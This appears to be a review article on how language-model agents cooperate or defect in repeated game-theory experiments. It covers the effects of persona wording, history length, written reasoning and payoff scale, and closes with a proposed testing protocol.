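| Scripted opponent | Agent always cooperates | Agent plays tit-for-tat | Agent always defects |
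|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 50 |

A tit-for-tat agent gets 0 in the first round against the defector and 1 in each of the other nine. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, less than half of what it would have earned by cooperating.

An unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat agent behave identically with the two friendlier scripts, cooperating in every round and earning 30 points. They differ only against the defector, where the unconditional cooperator cooperates in 100% of rounds and the tit-for-tat agent in 10%. The defector earns 50 points against the unconditional cooperator but only 14 against the tit-for-tat agent. It would have earned 30 against either by cooperating, so defecting benefits it only against the unconditional cooperator.

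Averaging over opponents doesn't solve the problem. If we add a fourth script that cooperates at random half the time, a tit-for-tat agent cooperates in about 66% of rounds overall. An agent that ignores its partner and cooperates at random in two-thirds of rounds has nearly the same average, but it would cooperate with the defector six or seven times instead of once.

An experiment may not show whether a model would retaliate if its partner mostly cooperates. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave 20 personas to four small open models, which played 15 rounds with the same payoffs against GPT-4.1 mini. Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds, and two of the models cooperated throughout most sessions. GPT-4.1 mini rarely exploited anyone, so those sessions can't show whether the two models would have retaliated. The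 study also recorded how often a player changed its move from one round to the next, but against a steady cooperator this switch rate is zero for both tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation.

In an older experiment, summarised by Leon and colleagues, Nicoló Fontana and colleagues had Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random, some more often than others. Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 tended not to defect first, and they kept cooperating unless the opponent defected in more than 30% of rounds. A random opponent doesn't respond to how the agent treats it, so each cooperative move lost the model points without making the opponent more likely to cooperate later. The experiment therefore measures tolerance of defection, in models that are now several generations old. Fontana and colleagues also used extra prompts to check that each model understood the rules,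 which is still worth copying.

### Reciprocity, retaliation and group resilience

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) replace the single cooperation rate with several measures of how an agent responds to others. They test five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Two are instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests, and three are reasoning models, also trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

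In the first test, each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four scripts. Each script cooperates with a probability that depends on the previous round. Two scripts are generous. They open with cooperation, always cooperate after the agent cooperates, and sometimes cooperate even after it defects. The other two are extortionate. The stronger extortioner opens with defection and never cooperates after the agent defects. It cooperates 69% of the time after mutual cooperation and 54% of the time after a round in which it defected and the agent cooperated.

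Jung and colleagues calculate two numbers from these games. Regime discrimination is the agent's cooperation rate with the generous scripts minus its rate with the extortionate ones. The conditional cooperation drop, which measures retaliation, is the agent's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after it cooperated and the partner defected. The drop is 1 for a tit-for-tat agent and 0 for one that always cooperates.

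The last column comes from a separate group test, described below.

| Model | Type | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop | Change in ordinary players' cooperation in mixed groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 | +11.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.9 |
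| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 | −11.5 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models can be too easy to exploit, while reasoning models pursue short-term gains and abandon cooperation. Llama's behavior fits the first claim, since it cooperated more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. The second claim needs qualifying, because Qwen and DeepSeek were the most reciprocal models in the test, and the reasoning models mostly reached mutual cooperation with generous partners. Their games ended near mutual defection mainly against the extortioners. Olmo hardly reacted to its partner, so the results don't split cleanly by model type.

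Extortioners are also an awkward test of good judgement, because an agent scores more by giving in to them. From the script's probabilities, an agent that always cooperates with the stronger extortioner can expect about 55 points over 30 rounds, while one that always defects gets 30. The extortioner scores about 113 against the cooperator, which is unfair, but the prompt told the agents to maximise their own total, so an agent should accept the bad deal in every round but the last. Punishing an extortioner makes sense if it can learn from the punishment, as a person might, but a script can't. An agent could therefore get a low discrimination score because it was passive or because it correctly worked out how to score the most points. An always-defect script would separate the two explanations, since cooperating with it never raises an agent's score, but the test didn't include one.

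Jung and colleagues read Qwen's written reasoning to see why it defected. In one example, it called the chance that its partner would cooperate p, calculated that cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, and defected because the second is always larger. The researchers call this short-horizon optimisation, but a perfectly patient agent would get the same result, because by this reasoning defecting earns more in each of the 30 rounds. Qwen's mistake was to treat p as fixed when its own moves affected it, which is an error in what it expected of its partner, not in how much it valued later rounds.

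It helped to remind the model, in one sentence, that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total over the game. Qwen's regime discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.80, largely because it cooperated more steadily with the generous scripts, while Llama's only moved from −0.12 to −0.10. The paper's group averages make the gain look almost twice as large because they compare Qwen's result with the reminder to the average of all three reasoning models without it.

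In the group test, five copies of a model played each other in pairs, ten rounds per pair. In the mixed groups, two of the five were told to be "resilient cooperators," who forgive occasional defections, retaliate only briefly and don't defect just because the game is about to end. The table shows how much more or less the other three cooperated than players in groups without resilient cooperators. The resilient cooperators' presence increased the others' cooperation with Qwen and DeepSeek, and reduced it with Llama and Gemma. Each ordinary player met two resilient cooperators and two ordinary players, so the gains may only mean that Qwen and DeepSeek cooperated with the players who cooperated with them.

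The resilient cooperators cooperated less in mixed groups than in groups of only their own kind, by 3.5 points with Qwen and 23.5 with Gemma. A persona that holds up among copies of itself may therefore weaken in groups that include other kinds of agents.

Jung and colleagues also ran single rounds with strangers who had a public reputation score. Reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with well-regarded strangers than with badly regarded ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. Telling the agent that its own choice would be public added 12 points for the reasoning models and 4 for the others. If its choice stays private, a purely selfish agent has no reason to cooperate in a single round, whatever the stranger's score.

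### The same game in different words

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested how much a model's cooperation depends on wording. Their October paper extends an audit Ye and colleagues published in May and uses the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma and four models, so it isn't an independent replication. Both audits used 30 games per condition and changed one part of the prompt at a time.

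The layout of the persona had the largest effects. Every version described a strategic player who maximises its long-term payoff and looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent, but one was a paragraph, one a bulleted list and one a small table. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the paragraph, 23.0% with the list and about 97% with the table.

The paragraph and the list differ slightly in content as well as layout. The paragraph ends with "staying competitive" as a subordinate phrase, while the list has a separate item about being strategic and competitive. The list and the table use the same phrases, apart from the table's row labels, but their results still differed by 74 points.

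A 20-point gain from a steering vector might be real and still disappear, or turn into a loss, when someone reformats the prompt.

Rewording the game had smaller effects. When the instructions called the two actions cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person, GPT-5.2 cooperated 19 points more often with a copy of itself. The other three models changed by 9 points or less, and only DeepSeek's increase of about 2 points was statistically significant. Another version described cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as riskier. This wording is misleading rather than neutral, because defecting is the safer choice. It guarantees at least 1 point, while cooperating can earn nothing.

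The format of the history mattered least. Ye and colleagues showed past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference was about 6 points, for GPT-5.2, and the other models showed no statistically significant differences. Every test used the same ten-round history, so the study didn't measure the effect of format in longer histories, which raise other problems.

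### Scripts compared with copies

Ye and colleagues also asked whether a rewording matters more when two copies of an agent play each other than when the agent plays a script. For each of four scripts (tit-for-tat, random, always-cooperate and always-defect), they measured how much the rewording changed the agent's cooperation rate. They then averaged the sizes of the four changes, ignoring their signs. Otherwise, a 40-point rise with one script and a 40-point fall with another would cancel out. Finally, they subtracted this average from the size of the change when two copies played each other. A positive gap means the rewording had a larger effect between copies.

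| Model | Persona change | Change against scripts (points) | Change between copies (points) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Paragraph to list | 27.1 | 75.2 | +48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Paragraph to list | 31.5 | 77.7 | +46.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Paragraph to list | 7.0 | 35.7 | +28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Paragraph to list | 10.1 | 1.3 | −8.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Paragraph to table | 58.9 | 1.2 | −57.8 |
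| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Paragraph to table | 42.9 | 14.3 | −28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Paragraph to table | 7.4 | 36.0 | +28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Paragraph to table | 5.5 | 7.7 | +2.2 (not significant) |

A test with only one kind of partner can miss a serious weakness. Changing the paragraph to a table moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by almost 59 points against scripted opponents, but looked harmless when the model played against copies of itself.

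Some of the positive gaps arise because, when copies of an agent play each other, the rewording changes how both behave, and each then reacts to the change in the other. The average over scripts also includes always-defect. Against it, an agent that retaliates soon stops cooperating under any wording, so rewording can make little difference.

The large negative gap for GPT-5.2 is stranger. In the May audit, the table persona earned 2 points more per round than the paragraph persona against the script that always cooperates. An agent playing that script earns 3 points a round if it always cooperates and 5 if it always defects, so the paragraph persona must have cooperated in almost every round and the table persona in almost none. Yet two copies with the table persona cooperated about 97% of the time, even though a copy that nearly always cooperates looks the same to the agent as a script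 that always does.

Something other than the partner's moves must have differed. It may again have been the wording, since the published history templates call the partner "Opponent," while the description of the two-model version uses "Other agent." If so, part of the gap comes from the change in wording. Anyone who uses this measure should give the agent exactly the same prompt in both settings.

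### Language and payoff size

Multiplying every payoff by 10 should make no difference to a rational player, because the patience thresholds worked out earlier are ratios, so the 10 cancels out. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10, and ran the games in English and Vietnamese (*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*).

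GPT-4o defected more as the numbers got smaller, Mistral Large defected more as they got larger, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. Some of this may reflect confusion about the rules rather than a change in cooperation. The payoffs in this game seem to have been penalties, which the players should keep low, and Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude was maximising them in the Vietnamese games with the smallest numbers.

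The same study also tested a change that should affect how much an agent contributes. In a three-player public goods game, it set the multiplier on the shared pool to 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. A player who contributes 10 points gets back about 3.7 at the lowest multiplier and 9.7 at the highest, a net loss of 6.3 points in the first case and 0.3 in the second. All three models contributed more as the multiplier rose. A good set of tests needs both changes that should affect an agent's behavior and changes that shouldn't, because an agent that ignores every change would pass a test made up only of the second kind.

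Language clearly affects cooperation, but the direction is uncertain. In the public goods game, the models cooperated more in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 points when they had a cooperative persona. GPT-4o had the widest gap and Mistral almost none. Huynh and colleagues also classified strategies in prisoner's dilemma games in five languages, but their paper is inconsistent about the results. Constant defection was most common in Arabic and Vietnamese according to the main text, but in English according to the appendix, which also reports the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese. Leon and colleagues cite work by Daniele Proverbio and colleagues in which English prompts produced more cooperation than Arabic or Mandarin ones. These results come from models released in 2024, so it is better to test an agent in every language it will use than to expect any particular ranking.

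### A test protocol

The following is enough for a first test of an altered agent, using ten-round games.

1. **Choose the opponents.** Use always-defect to measure exploitability, always-cooperate to see whether the agent takes advantage of others, and tit-for-tat to see whether it can sustain cooperation. Add a random script, and one that cooperates except for a single defection in round 4. The agent's moves after that defection show how forgiving it is. Then have the agent play a copy of itself.

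2. **Choose the rewordings.** Start from the prompt the agent will have in use and change one thing at a time: the layout of the persona, the names of the two actions, the format of the history, the language and the size of the payoffs. Swap the action names as well as replacing them, in case the agent just prefers a word. Have someone check that each version has the same meaning, which the "safer" description of cooperation would have failed.

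3. **Include an unaltered control.** Run the original agent through every test, since an altered agent's score under one wording means nothing without the original's score under the same wording. A placebo is useful too, such as a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, or an irrelevant text as long as the added prompt.

4. **Decide on the number of runs.** Count games and not moves, because moves within a game depend on each other. If s is the standard deviation of the cooperation rate from game to game, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two sets of n games is about 1.96 × s × √(2/n). Games between models can settle into constant cooperation or constant defection, which pushes s toward its maximum of 0.5. The margin with 30 games is then about 25 points, enough to detect the 75-point effect of a persona's layout but not a 10-point effect of steering. Narrowing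 the margin to 10 points would take about 190 games per condition. With steadier play, at s = 0.2, 30 games are enough for that. Keep the randomness of the model's answers at the level it will have in use, because with none at all the repeated games against a deterministic script may be identical.

5. **Record every move and both players' points.** From these, calculate the agent's cooperation rate separately after the partner cooperated and after it defected, along with its opening move and its move in the last round. Keep its explanations apart from its moves, since steering can change one without the other.

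6. **Count unreadable answers separately.** When Ye and colleagues could not extract a move after one retry, their program recorded a defection. Under that rule, an agent whose text strong steering has damaged would look like a selfish one. Ask the agent a few questions about the rules and payoffs too, in every wording and language.

Six kinds of opponent, six prompts (the original and five rewordings), three versions of the agent and 30 runs of each combination make 3,240 games and 37,800 decisions. If that is too many, it is better to keep only the rewordings most likely to occur in use before cutting any opponents. The results should include the difference between the altered and the original agent for each opponent and wording, including the worst case. If an alteration raises cooperation with tit-for-tat under all six wordings and leaves the agent's response to always-defect unchanged,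 it is ready for longer games. If the effect changes sign when the persona is written as a list, the builder should fix the prompt first.

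## Long games: the effects of memory and explicit reasoning

A ten-round test misses problems that take longer to develop, including one that comes from memory. An agent in a long game may have dozens of past rounds in its prompt, and Liu and colleagues found that agents often cooperate less when they can see more of the game's history.

Game theory gives no reason to expect this. Tit-for-tat requires seeing only the last round, and so does a version of grim trigger that cooperates only if both players cooperated in that round. A player who sees 80 past rounds can still use either rule by ignoring all but the last.

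### Seven models, four games, nine history lengths

In each game, copies of the same model played one of the four social dilemmas described at the start: the two-player prisoner's dilemma, traveler's dilemma or trust game, or the three-player public goods game. Depending on the run, the agents could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. Liu and colleagues ran each combination three times. They told every agent to maximise its long-run total payoff, said that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and asked it to reason briefly in writing before each move.

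With these instructions, a selfish agent had ample reason to cooperate with a partner who would retaliate. For the prisoner's dilemma, the grim-trigger threshold was 0.5. The same formula (the gain from betrayal divided by the gap between betrayal and mutual defection) gives the thresholds for the other three games:

- In the public goods game, it is (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 1), also 0.5.
- In the traveler's dilemma, undercutting a claim of 5 with 4 earns 6, so it is (6 − 5)/(6 − 2), or 0.25.
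- In the trust game, the partner who can keep the money needs (20 − 10)/(20 − 4), or about 0.63.

All four thresholds are far below 0.99. The table shows the cooperation rates with 2 and with 80 visible rounds, in percent.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
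| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of these 28 settings as showing a "memory curse." In those 18, cooperation fell by between 3 points (Mistral in the trust game) and 85 points (GPT-OSS-120B in the same game), with a median of about 39. In the other ten settings, cooperation stayed at 90% or higher at every history length of two rounds or more.

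No model resists the effect of longer memory in every game. Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated in three games, but in the trust game its cooperation rate fell from 100% when it could see one past round to 51% with two and 7% with 80. GPT-OSS-120B never defected in the prisoner's dilemma once it could see any history, yet it almost stopped cooperating in the other three games. Testing how memory affects an agent in one game therefore doesn't reliably show how it will affect the agent in another.

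Even a short history can sharply reduce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of moves with two visible rounds, 84.9% with three, 36.2% with five and 23.4% with ten. The rate was 12.3% with 40 rounds and 20.6% with 80, but the three runs with 80 rounds varied so much that this small rise means little.

Three runs is a small sample for games that can settle into opposite patterns. With 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% cooperation in the traveler's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 47 points. That average and spread require one run with nearly full cooperation and two with almost none. In a later repeat of the public goods game with 80 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 21%, compared with 5% in the main experiment. Cooperation clearly declines in general, but the exact rate in any one cell is uncertain.

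### How long the games really were

If each game had a 99% chance of continuing after every round, games would last 100 rounds on average, and only about one in 150 would reach round 500. More than half would end before filling an 80-round history. Liu and colleagues describe 500 rounds as a maximum in one place and as the length of every game in another.

The second description seems to be correct: the games ran for the full 500 rounds, and the 99% chance appeared only in the prompt. The reported count of 378,000 reasoning texts is exactly the product of 28 settings, 9 history lengths, 3 runs and 500 rounds.

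The agents had no way to discover this, so their reasons to cooperate are unchanged, but it affects how much the decline would matter in games that really ended at random. Few such games would reach the late rounds, which count for a lot in the 500-round averages. The paper also reports average rewards that weight each round at 0.99 times the one before, which are closer to what an agent could expect in the kind of game described to it. For Gemma in the trust game, the plain average fell from 8.59 points a round with two visible rounds to 5.19 with 80, while the weighted average fell from 8.79 to 6.32. The longer history still reduces the weighted average, but the loss is about a quarter smaller.

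With 80 visible rounds, the weighted figure is higher than the plain one because cooperation was better early in the game than later. A short test would miss much of this decline, because an agent that can see 10 rounds and one that can see 80 receive the same history in the first ten rounds.

The cooperation rate also exaggerates some of the declines. In the traveler's dilemma, only the highest claim, 5, counts as cooperation. Qwen's rate fell from 89% to 8%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, about what each player gets if both claim 4. GPT-OSS-20B's payoff fell to 2.17, close to the 2 that each player gets if both make the lowest claim. The two models' cooperation rates differ by only five points, although Qwen kept most of the benefit of cooperating and GPT-OSS-20B lost nearly all of it.

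### What the agents wrote

Liu and colleagues first looked for a cause by counting words from two lists in the agents' written reasoning. One list contained forward-looking terms, such as "future," "long-term," "forgive" and "mutual benefit," and the other contained terms about risk and past behaviour, such as "exploit," "pattern" and "consistently." With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the matches in the ten stable settings and 34% in the 18 declining ones.

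Liu and colleagues also compared cooperative words with defensive ones. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, cooperative words fell from 35.6 per thousand with two visible rounds to 15.3 with 80, while defensive words fell slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9. The other four models in this comparison showed a weaker version of the same pattern. They conclude that agents lose cooperative intent rather than becoming more suspicious.

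The counts can't show that the change in wording caused the change in play. "Continue cooperating" counts as forward-looking, but an agent can only write it if there is cooperation to continue. An agent whose partner has defected for 80 rounds will write something else, whatever its attitude to the future. A more informative test would be whether the forward-looking words disappear before the first defection or only after it.

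The forward-looking list also mixes patience with other motives. "Long-term" relates to how much weight an agent gives later rounds, "forgive" to how it responds to a betrayal, and "mutual benefit" perhaps to concern for the partner. A lower score therefore doesn't show that the agent has become less patient.

Individual answers help explain how cooperation gets stuck. In a public goods game with 20 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B decided to contribute only if both opponents contributed first. If all three players follow this form of conditional cooperation, nobody ever contributes. By round 500 of a game with 80 visible rounds, the model's written reasoning only copied the previous round's result, in which all three players had defected, and it defected again.

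### Short memories against long ones

Liu and colleagues tested whether long memory makes an agent less cooperative by letting Player 1 see two rounds of history in a trust game and Player 2 see 80. Player 1 cooperated more than Player 2 with all five models tested, by 10 to 28 points.

The trust game's two roles have different payoffs, and only one role gains by betraying a cooperator. The published results don't include the reverse arrangement, with the long memory given to Player 1, so the gap could partly reflect the role. The public goods game avoids this problem because all three players have the same payoffs. The table gives the group's cooperation rate, in percent, for each mixture of short and long memories. The last column compares the two kinds of player in groups with one short-memory player and two long-memory players.

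| Model | Three short | Two short, one long | One short, two long | Three long | Short-memory player's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.5 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 50.7 | +5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 28.2 | 15.9 | 21.2 | +32.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 82.6 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 45.8 | +0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.3 | 61.8 | 56.0 | 50.8 | +21.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | −0.1 |

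For GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral, the results support the idea that long memory makes an agent less cooperative, and that its partners then cooperate less too. Llama-4-Scout doesn't fit this pattern, because its groups that mixed long and short memories cooperated more than groups with only short memories. One short-memory player seems to have been enough to prevent the decline in cooperation.

A short memory can also hurt the agent that has it. Among the GPT-OSS-20B agents, the one short-memory player contributed in 37.7% of rounds and the other two in 5.0%. These rates imply that it earned about 0.86 points a round and the others about 1.19 each. It could have guaranteed itself 1 point a round by never contributing, so its partners were exploiting its willingness to try cooperating again.

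### Replacing the past with invented cooperation

A prompt with 80 past rounds is longer than one with two, and it usually contains more defections. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. The table shows percentage cooperation rates in the trust game. The first column comes from the main experiment, where agents saw only two real rounds.

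| Model | 2 real rounds only | 2 real, 78 invented | 40 real, 40 invented | 80 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 84.0 | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 36.3 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 97.4 | 31.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 87.9 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 45.4 | 28.5 | 34.8 |

This is the strongest of the four tests. Models still cooperated after a long history if that history showed cooperation. All five cooperated more when 78 invented rounds were added to the two real ones than with the two real rounds alone, so a long history can raise cooperation as well as lower it. Most of this increase had disappeared once 40 of the rounds were real.

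A second version used the traveler's dilemma. It compared an invented history of full cooperation with one that also included rounds in which both players made the lowest claim. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 41.8% of moves after the cooperative history and 3.1% after the mixed one. Mistral's rate fell from 52.4% to 28.8%. The two Llama models stayed near 100%, but this may not show resistance to memories of defection, because the mix of rounds reflected agents' earlier moves. If it was based on each model's own games, the Llama agents saw hardly any defections.

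These results don't show how the record affects the next move. The model, as a text predictor, might be continuing the pattern in its prompt. Or it might be reasonably inferring from 78 rounds of cooperation that its partner will cooperate again.

A different invented history, in which the agent always cooperated and its partner always defected, could distinguish an agent that repeats its own past moves from one that learns about its partner. The first should keep cooperating, and the second should stop.

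### Playing without written reasoning

In the last test, Liu and colleagues told the agents to output only their move. With 80 past rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100% of its moves in the trust game, compared with 6.9% when it reasoned first. Qwen's cooperation rate in the traveler's dilemma was 85.2% without reasoning and 8.0% with it.

Those are the two largest differences. Across all 28 settings, cooperation was lower with reasoning in 17, the same in seven and higher in four, with an average difference of about 10 points. In one of those four, Gemma contributed to the public good in 53% of moves when it reasoned but never when it answered directly.

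Long histories also reduced cooperation in some settings without any written reasoning. Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate in the trust game fell from 42.7% with two visible rounds to 10.2% with 80, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 90.6% to 1.6%. The GPT-OSS result is harder to interpret because OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to reason before answering, and they may still do so when told not to explain a move. This may be why the two GPT-OSS models have the smallest worst-case differences in the comparison, at 5 and 17 points.

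Reasoning can reduce cooperation even when models can't see any past defections. In prisoner's dilemma games with no visible history, the seven models cooperated in 97% of moves on average without reasoning and in 43% with it. But with one past round visible, all seven cooperated in at least 99% of moves when reasoning. This is roughly what good strategic calculation should produce, since a selfish player has no reason to cooperate if its partner can't see what it did, but may have a good reason if its partner can.

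In the results without reasoning, the figures for three visible rounds may be unreliable. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 60.9% of trust-game moves at that length, but in 100% at every other length from one round up. Gemma contributed to the public good in 79.2% of moves at that length and in none at any other. Both unusual figures are close to the corresponding figures with reasoning, so these runs may have used the wrong prompt.

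### Reasoning models in public goods games

Two studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason before answering contribute less to public goods. In both, the prompt described the game without giving the agent a goal.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) begins with a single-round game. Four players have 100 points each, and the game doubles all contributions and shares them equally among the four. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so a selfish player keeps the points. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning.

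One of the published examples has five steps, and the last includes ensuring "self-interest," though the prompt did not include that instruction. The additional reasoning seems to have produced a selfish goal as well as a way to achieve it.

Li and Shirado then compared related models with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 single-round games.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
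|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The first three rows compare separate models, which may differ in other parts of their training. Claude is the cleanest comparison because the same model played with its thinking mode off and on. It shows one of the smallest effects, so reasoning doesn't have to lead to defection.

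The effect of reasoning also depends on how often the models cooperate without it. In their own single-round games, Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected whether or not they reasoned. Reasoning can't lower a cooperation rate that is already close to zero, so the contrast in these older models may not appear in newer ones.

When the public goods game lasted ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents continued to cooperate, while groups of four o1 agents cooperated only about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o cooperated less and o1 cooperated more, until both cooperated at similar rates, in less than half of all moves. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in the same group, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

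Li and Shirado told the agents in advance only that future interactions were uncertain. After each round, they announced another with the same group. An opening defection is therefore easy to justify, but by round five or six an agent had good evidence that the game might continue. If the other three players would stop contributing after a betrayal, a selfish player does better by contributing when the chance of another round exceeds one in three, since (250 − 200)/(250 − 100) = 1/3. The o1 agents may have missed this, or they may have correctly concluded that the others, who also rarely contributed, wouldn't reward them for contributing.

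*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added rewards and punishments. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round they chose whether to join a group that allowed these, and then how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to their group's pool, which grew by 60%. An agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or to take three away. If everyone contributed everything and nobody punished anyone, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

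| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 37.0 |

The reasoning models contributed less than the others, and o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the highest setting was run only once.

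The o3-mini agents, however, received only 37 tokens each per round, less than if they had all done nothing. A contributed token creates 0.6 tokens of extra value, so their average contribution of 12.6 should have brought each agent about 47.5 tokens. Punishment probably explains the shortfall, because each token spent on it destroys four in total.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the agents' stated reasons. Agents in groups that became less cooperative appealed more often to equilibrium play and free-riding, while those in groups that became more cooperative talked about collective benefit. As with the word counts, these explanations may partly reflect what had already happened in the game. Self-interested reasoning can also support cooperation. In games with repetition, reputation, mediators or contracts, Tewolde and colleagues found that models justified most of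 their choices, including choices to cooperate, at least partly by self-interest.

### Projects that pay nothing at first

In an ordinary public goods game, every contribution produces some return at once. Many real projects, such as building a bridge, yield nothing until the group has contributed enough. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (ICLR 2026) tests two small models in a game with such a threshold. Qwen2.5-7B agents tended to free-ride and their groups stagnated, while groups of Llama3-8B agents reached the profitable stage.

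The study describes Qwen as the stronger reasoner and Llama as more intuitive, and concludes that rationality caused the failure. Two models are too few to support that conclusion. They come from different companies and differ in much more than reasoning, and neither was trained to reason at length before answering.

The finding about messages is more useful. Cooperation rose and became more stable when agents made specific numerical commitments, while vague slogans helped only a little. A promise to contribute 8 tokens can change what its recipient expects without making the recipient more patient, and the group can check later whether the sender kept it. Expectations matter a great deal in this kind of project because even a perfectly patient agent should contribute nothing if it believes the others will never finish the bridge.

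### Calculation, imitation or a misjudged horizon

Better calculation of self-interest explains most of the single-round results, because defecting is the selfish choice in a single round and models that reason are more likely to find it. The same explanation fits the decline in long games less well, because a selfish agent that expects many more rounds has good reason to try to escape mutual defection.

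In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates once while its partner defects loses 100 points. If the move restores cooperation for good, the agent gains 100 points in every later round, worth 9,900 in total at a discount factor of 0.99. The attempt is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1% chance of success. An agent that never tries must either be almost certain that its partner won't respond or have failed to weigh these payoffs.

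A long history makes such an attempt harder to notice. A single cooperative move is one of four visible moves when the agents see two rounds, but one of 160 when they see 80. If models mostly continue the pattern they see, both agents will ignore it. This explanation fits the experiment with invented cooperation, GPT-OSS-20B's copied result in round 500, and the finding that some models declined without writing any reasoning. But an agent that treats the record as strong evidence about its partner would behave in much the same way, so imitation isn't yet proven.

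A misjudgment of how long the game will last is the weakest explanation for the effect of history length. Every prompt stated the same 99% chance of another round, so this information can't by itself explain why cooperation changed with the number of visible rounds. A long record might still weaken that sentence's influence on the model. Changing the stated chance from 99% to 30% while keeping the history fixed would test this, since 30% is too low to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the model behaves the same way in both cases, it isn't using the stated chance.

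These explanations probably work together. Reasoning makes a model more responsive to its incentives, and the record determines what it expects from its partner. When play starts well, both support cooperation. After a few defections, the record leads the model to expect more, and defecting becomes the best reply to a partner that expects the same. An instruction to think long-term doesn't correct that expectation, which may be why it didn't preserve cooperation in the 18 settings where it declined.

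A builder could limit the damage by, for example, showing the agent only the last few rounds or summarizing older ones. Liu and colleagues suggest summaries and selective forgetting as future work, so only the short window has direct support so far, and it can leave the agent open to exploitation.

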